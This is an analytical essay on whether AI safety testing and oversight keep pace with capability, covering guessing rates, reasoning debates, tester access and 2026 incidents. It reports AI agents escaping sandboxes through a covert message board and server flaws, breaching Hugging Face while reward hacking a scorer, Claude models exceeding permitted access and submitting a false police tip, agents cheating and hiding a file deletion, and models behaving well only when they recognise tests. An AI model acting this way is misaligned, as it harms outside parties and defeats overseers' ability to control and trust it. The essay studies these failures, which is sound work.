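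Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark tests models on factual questions about many subjects. It reports how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, although "guessing rate" is a better description. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, not to half of all questions.

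The figures for the GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis's November test. The others are in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

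The Gemini models ran at a lower effort setting than the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but effort probably explains little of the gap. On an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 overall at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, according to Artificial Analysis. If lower effort had cut its guessing to Gemini's level, its score at high effort would have been far higher.

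A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would score 0%. Carbon answers 58% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, while Argon answers 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly. The overall scores fit a rule that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. By that rule, Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 knows more than Carbon, but about one in five of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon.

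Carbon attempts 12 or 13 more questions in every hundred than Argon and gets about ten more right. Most users would find that worthwhile, though perhaps not a doctor checking a dose. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 also declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, but it gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and its overall score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

The size of the spread is strong evidence that frequent guessing is not a limit common to all language models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, without losing accuracy. The rate rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a tiny model can decline to answer, as MiniCPM5-1B showed with the lowest rate, 1%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because tests reward guessing.

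Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to fix. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of mostly open-weight models to estimate the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training computation. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, models that had only been pre-trained already came close to that score. So later training seems to add little knowledge, although it can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. A lab that wants a more knowledgeable model has to train a bigger one or add web search, and web search exposes the model to prompt injection.

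### From "The Illusion of Thinking" to the proofs of 2026

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became one of the best-known arguments that reasoning models don't really reason. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on easy versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, even when they were given the solution method.

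Sinha and colleagues replied that this was a failure of execution, since the models followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong. The puzzle's arithmetic supports them. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. It would appear to reach a sudden limit even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

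Other replies criticised the test itself. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, that had no solution. Writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle could also exceed the models' output limits, while a short program that generates the moves would not. Khan and colleagues called the result an "agentic gap" because the models had no tools.

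Two of Apple's findings still support its argument. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, which a constant error rate doesn't explain. One model also made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a handful in the river puzzle, which needs far fewer moves and is probably less common in training data. This suggests that performance depended on familiarity as well as length.

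AI's mathematical results in 2026 are much harder to explain by familiarity with the material. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, but the model's proof was itself innovative. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers as writing that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to meriting publication in a top journal.

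The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reported that an internal OpenAI model had soon solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was about what happens when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Yuen (2026), who had spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student, described "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems.

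These results refute the claim that language models can't reason their way to anything new. The models could not have copied the answers from their training data, because nobody had found them yet. There is also evidence that models don't hit a limit at some fixed task length. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which involves writing it in a language that lets software check every step. The proof is long and difficult, and formalising it takes far more steps than any puzzle in the Apple study.

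The checking software explains much of this, because an error then delays the model instead of ruining the proof. Shojaee and colleagues measured how often models succeed without any such help. That rate can't be calculated from a list of solved problems, because labs announce the problems their models solve and rarely report how many they tried. The proofs show that the supposed ceiling on reasoning was wrong, but they are little evidence of how often a model's reasoning is sound when nobody checks it.

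Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects. For a given amount of pre-training computation, the best attainable score on hard mathematics problems kept rising as training methods improved. On four of the other five benchmarks, including those for science questions and general knowledge, the best score barely changed. These best scores are limits only for models of a given size, not for language models in general. The data for this comparison end in March 2025, before most of the progress in mathematics.

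### Which limits fell, eased or persist

Models have passed the supposed limit on mathematical reasoning. Compounding errors and poor recall in long texts have eased considerably, but models still fail too often for many kinds of unsupervised work. Frequent guessing should no longer count as an architectural limit, since Google has released models that seldom do it. Developers can make prompt injection rare but can't rule it out, which is what matters most for security. None of these measurements tests whether a model can keep learning after its training ends.

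Progress has been fastest where software can give a model feedback on its errors. A proof checker does this for mathematics, but no program can list everything a model left out of a summary, and an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction may get no sign that anything went wrong. If this feedback explains the faster progress, weaknesses will keep shrinking quickly in work that software can check and more slowly elsewhere. A lab could disprove this explanation by building a model that, without any outside check, handles long, messy tasks as reliably as models handle checked mathematics.

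This record weakens the claim that models are close to a ceiling and fits better with the claim that more capable systems expose old weaknesses. But fast progress alone doesn't push a system to its limits. The company in the prompt-injection example could give the better model the same work and permissions and be about five times safer.

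## Are testing, safeguards and oversight keeping up?

If companies give agents more work as the agents improve, people also have to get better at catching the agents' failures. It is hard to tell whether they are. Researchers can plot capability as a trend, such as METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The evidence on safety infrastructure is mostly grades, incident counts and written reports, which share no unit with time horizons, so the claim that capability "outpaces" safety means little until someone specifies how to measure it.

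Three measures seem fair: whether testers are getting more or less time with models and access to them, how much effort an expert needs to get past the safeguards, and how long it takes for a working safeguard to arrive after a dangerous ability or behaviour appears. This last measure, the lag, is the easiest to compare with capability because METR's doubling time is also measured in days.

### What the grades and counts measure

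Anthropic received the top grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, Axios reported. They relied mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer the survey, all failed. The grades therefore partly reflect how much a company discloses, and a lab with good but unpublished safeguards would score badly.

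Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in the controls they need. That is a fair point about a bank running its own copy, but a user who wants to do harm won't add them.

The index can't show whether safety is falling behind, because each grade describes one moment. Comparing editions is also risky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 33 indicators in an earlier edition, so a company's grade could change because the reviewers assessed different things.

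Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The demanding standard only partly explains these low scores. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, by making only promises that at least one of the twelve had already made.

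Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study covers what companies wrote, not what they did, and it came out before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

Incident counts record actual events, but they depend heavily on who is looking. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024 (cited in Wray, 2026, *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*). But if the number of AI users doubled over the same year, incidents per user fell by 22%. Better reporting also raises the count, so a country that improved its safety infrastructure could appear to become more dangerous.

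The AI Index also found that developers report results on capability benchmarks much more often than on benchmarks for responsible AI. Governments have a similar imbalance. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they studied were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker at technical testing and at verifying that companies comply.

### Time and access for testers

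In the summer of 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap stopped them from running large evaluations.

Short tests are a problem because rare failures take many runs to find. Suppose a failure happens with probability $p$ on each run. The chance of $n$ runs without one is $(1-p)^n$, and this drops to 5% when

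$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence for a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 such runs, and an agent with that failure rate would still fail about 100 times in a million jobs. Longer tasks make each run slower, and the usage caps prevent testers from making up for this by running many copies at once.

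Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher cybersecurity benchmark made from serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where governments also bid. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

All this evidence comes from a handful of testers, who have an interest in getting more time. The labs could settle the question by publishing how long each tester had with each model. For now the labs give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' "good side".

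At least one tester has gained much deeper access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' chains of thought. It also reviewed non-public evidence about whether agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies. The companies had approval over which of that evidence METR published. METR's later assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

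This kind of access is probably more useful than an extra week before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. The incidents of 2026 support his argument. But one nonprofit with a few dozen competing demands can't replace a system of regular outside testing at every lab.

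### Models that recognise tests

More testing time helps less if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Say a model misbehaves in a share $q$ of real tasks, recognises a share $a$ of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it has recognised. Testers will then measure a failure rate of

$$q(1-a)$$

If $q$ is 1% and the model recognises half of its tests, testers measure a failure rate of 0.5%. If the next model recognises 90% of them, they measure 0.1%. The failure rate seems to have fallen fivefold, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Evaluation awareness can therefore produce false evidence that models are getting safer, which is worse than no evidence.

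Newer models do seem better at recognising tests. *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notas de investigación*, examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked artificial. This skill differs slightly from telling a test apart from real work, but it is still a problem because a model could behave well on anything that resembled an alignment test.

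Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises from an outside partner and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

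The false instructions don't fully excuse the models. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

More realistic tests are the obvious answer to evaluation awareness, but they can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default,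 which makes its tests safer but probably easier for models to recognise as tests.

### How strong the safeguards are

UK AISI has also produced the best evidence that safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The newer model took about 40 times as long. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete grew only about 1.7-fold over six months, based on AISI's estimated doubling time of eight months.

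The figures of 40 and 1.7 don't show that safeguards are ahead, because expert effort and task length are different quantities and two models are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguard strength varied greatly between developers and types of request, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In the summer of 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

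Still, a 40-fold increase turns an hour's work into a full working week, which is enough to put off most casual attackers. A determined group would carry on, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with others, who can use it until the developer blocks it.

None of this protects models whose weights are public. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which draws on more than 100 independent experts, warns that users can remove the safeguards from such models and run them unmonitored. It also finds significant limitations in technical safeguards generally, as Wray notes. AISI's report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that still holds, an ability that first appears in a well-guarded model in January could be available without safeguards between May and September. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay unguarded access, and somebody has to use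 the delay to take precautions such as patching software and screening orders for dangerous biological material.

Labs have also put their strongest safeguards on the models their customers use. The worst incident of 2026 began inside the labs, where researchers often turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 898 tasks based on flaws in real programs. Most of the agents ran on an internal research prototype, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked in isolated environments without direct internet access but could download software through an internal server.

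The trouble had started two months earlier. OpenAI set out the events in its technical report:

- In May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around that time.
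- On 26 June, agents doing ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server crash. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, cut off the agents' access and blocked the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July.
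- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by a different method and began reaching the internet through another, previously unknown flaw.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents used login details that people had accidentally made public, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected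 its agents to the attack a day later and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) said in that first announcement that the models had been trying to steal the test's answers. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) corrected this account after six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices. Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They then spent nearly all their effort on getting the automatic scorer to accept answers obtained by cheating, an elaborate form of reward hacking. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

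The correction is good evidence that outside oversight can work. The investigators took no payment, read about 1,300 transcripts and reported that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt writes that the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It left out the questions that matter most for whether the incident could happen again, including the months of warning signs, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what fixes it planned. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

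### Claude on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of smaller failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

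In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly chosen web pages, making up an example task for each and carrying it out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

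Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

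Anthropic blames most of these cases on "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

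The false tip didn't require a strong model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and almost any agent can fill in a web form. The failure came from sending a model onto the live web with an incomplete list of prohibitions and nobody watching. The incident is good evidence that oversight was weak, but little evidence that rising capability was the reason.

### Poor security or uncontrollable models?

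The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar point about the whole summer in *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of their September essay for MIT Technology Review. They argue that the hacking incidents were really about inadequate security, and that talk of "runaway models" makes a company's products look powerful while shifting responsibility from the company to the product.

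Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing group Palisade Research, draws the opposite conclusion in *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). He says the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway", which suggests that developers can't reliably control them. One of the outside investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

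OpenAI's timeline includes plenty of ordinary security failures. Many agents shared the same login details, staff let a test continue after an alert, and incident responders didn't understand what the message board meant. Any competent security team could have done better on each, and the failures can be explained without a theory about the models' goals.

The events after 7 July are harder to explain this way. OpenAI had found the takeover and blocked the known flaws, as a security team normally would. Within about a day, agents were reaching the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Ordinary patching relies on new flaws taking attackers a while to find, and this one didn't. Gebru and Bender are right about who was responsible, but better habits alone might not have been enough.

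Their argument weakens the claim that fast capability growth caused the failure. But it doesn't support the view that safety infrastructure is keeping up, because if the models were unremarkable and still got out, the infrastructure was even worse than it looked.

### How long failures went unnoticed

In the incidents, the number of days between a failure and the developer's discovery of it directly measures part of the lag.

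| Failure | Happened | Developer identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access | January | August | About 7 months |

With a doubling time of 110 days, time horizons grow by about 6% in nine days, by 57% in 72 days and almost fourfold in seven months. A lab that takes seven months to discover a failure is learning about a model much weaker than the ones it now has. Discovering a failure in nine days is far better, but that was still long enough for hundreds of agents to finish their attack.

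These delays don't show that oversight is getting slower, because there are no comparable figures for earlier years. The delays are also known only for failures that somebody eventually found.

The seven-month case shows that a lab's search can miss relevant transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and came across it in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, more than any human team could have read. This turned up no other cases as serious. Stronger models can make oversight harder, but they can also help with it if someone decides to run such a search.

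The labs reacted within weeks of the incidents becoming public. OpenAI tightened its network controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and wrote that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". It also plans more chain-of-thought monitoring, changes to training and a stronger incident response process. Anthropic moved some teams to security work until they had met set criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both labs paused some training or releases, but neither stopped them altogether.

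Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the most direct fix, an automatic classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier was in place by 31 August, about seven weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, which is quick for a new safeguard. But it is aimed at escapes, and Haiku had permission to be on the web, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip.

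Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent escapes as agents improve.

### Laws, inspections and audits

Governments did more in 2026 than in any earlier year. The US checks on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 show that a government can delay a frontier model when it wants to. But these checks were decisions about particular models, so a lab can't plan around them as it could around a published standard.

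The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts internal testing, where the summer's incidents happened, beyond the law's reach.

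In the United States, states have moved first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A short deadline is a clear improvement, but it doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

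California can also fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, including the parts about models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company can't break a commitment that says it "may consider" pausing. The maximum fine is about 0.001 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November.

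Audits could help with vague promises, because an auditor can examine what a company does. But Illinois won't require annual audits until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If time horizons kept growing at their recent rate, they would be roughly 30 times as long by then as when the governor signed the law in July 2026. That is a long extrapolation, but even if growth were much slower, the first auditors would be examining very different models from the ones legislators had in mind.

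A US deadline for labs to hire outside auditors comes much sooner, on 31 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). How useful the audits are will depend on the terms of access, as the narrow agreement for the Hugging Face investigation showed.

### Research that has to pay off sooner

Safety researchers are adjusting to the pace too. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team said it would shift from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some monitors for its working systems on tools that do this.

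Monitors like these could help with evaluation awareness, since they might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when it writes nothing about it. The team says the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Working on what can help soon makes sense if much stronger models are a year or two away. But it will leave fewer people working towards a full explanation of what a model is doing. If the monitors miss the cases that matter, Anthropic will have less understanding of its models to rely on.

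## Do more capable models behave more safely?

Weak oversight would matter less if models became safer as they became more capable, because each new model would need less watching than the last. The race would then offset some of the risk it creates. If models instead behave worse as they become more capable, safety falls further behind, because both the harm a model could do and the chance that it does it increase.

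### Which safety tests mostly measure capability

Labs often publish rising scores on safety benchmarks, but a model can do better on such a test just by knowing more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later published the statement against Anthropic. Their method has three steps:

1. Give many models the same capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale.
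2. Combine the results into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this single score captured 71% of the variation in results.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, then measure how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. For $n$ models without ties it is

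$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 80%.

The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

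| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
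| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first four safety tests in the table measure capability as well as most capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded the same of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. They call presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing", and they want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

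Whether more capable models seem better calibrated can depend on how calibration is scored. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, but that score had a 95.5% correlation with capability. A model that is 90% confident in its answers and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score also penalises uncertainty, by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

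A high correlation with capability means that the property would probably have improved without any safety research. Users still benefit if stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, and the capability race does help here. The negative results are more worrying, though the one for weapons knowledge is almost automatic. A model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology, but this doesn't show that it is more willing to share it.

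With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0% to 70%, and the uncertainty is greater because several models came from the same families. The models tested were from 2024 and included Llama-3 70B. A correlation across models also can't separate the effect of capability from that of the developer. If the labs with the strongest models also do the most safety training, their models will look safer even if capability itself has no effect on safety.

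### Newer comparisons across models

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy and hate speech to self-replication, and also tried five jailbreak methods. Claude models scored safest overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. Nearly all the models did well on familiar kinds of harmful content and much worse on risks from agents, scientific research and loss of control.

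More capable models weren't consistently safer. Far fewer attacks on basic safety succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview than against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence, since the special version may also have had less safety training. Results also depended heavily on the test. The Llama models seemed robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks made harmful answers several times as common, and in some cases far more common than that.

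Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is about refusals. It introduced a Safety Index on 1 December, which combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects. If the index rewarded only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

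The index is a poor guide to whether capability itself makes models safer. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where filters can block a request before the model answers, but it runs open-weight models without such filters. This reflects fairly accurately what a malicious user would face. However, the most capable models are mostly proprietary, so they would tend to score better even if capability had no effect on how often the models themselves refuse.

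Agents are the most relevant comparison for the race because labs are adding autonomy fastest there. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company also launched on 1 December, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

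| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

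The developer seems to matter more than capability, although some of the strongest models cheat least. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, cheated almost as rarely as Astra, while Neon, which is also close to the frontier, cheated ten times as often as Astra. Capability can't explain much of that gap. OpenAI's low rates are recent. As recently as June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. The two tests differ, so their results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a lab can greatly reduce cheating in a few months if it tries.

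How often models cheat also depends on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a server. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. All but one model cheated. Telling the models that cheating would mean automatic failure, and listing the forbidden behaviours, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

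Cheating raises capability scores, which is a problem for any study that correlates capability with safety. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' results fivefold. A benchmark that doesn't detect cheating will make some of the least honest models look more capable than they are.

### Training a model to please its grader

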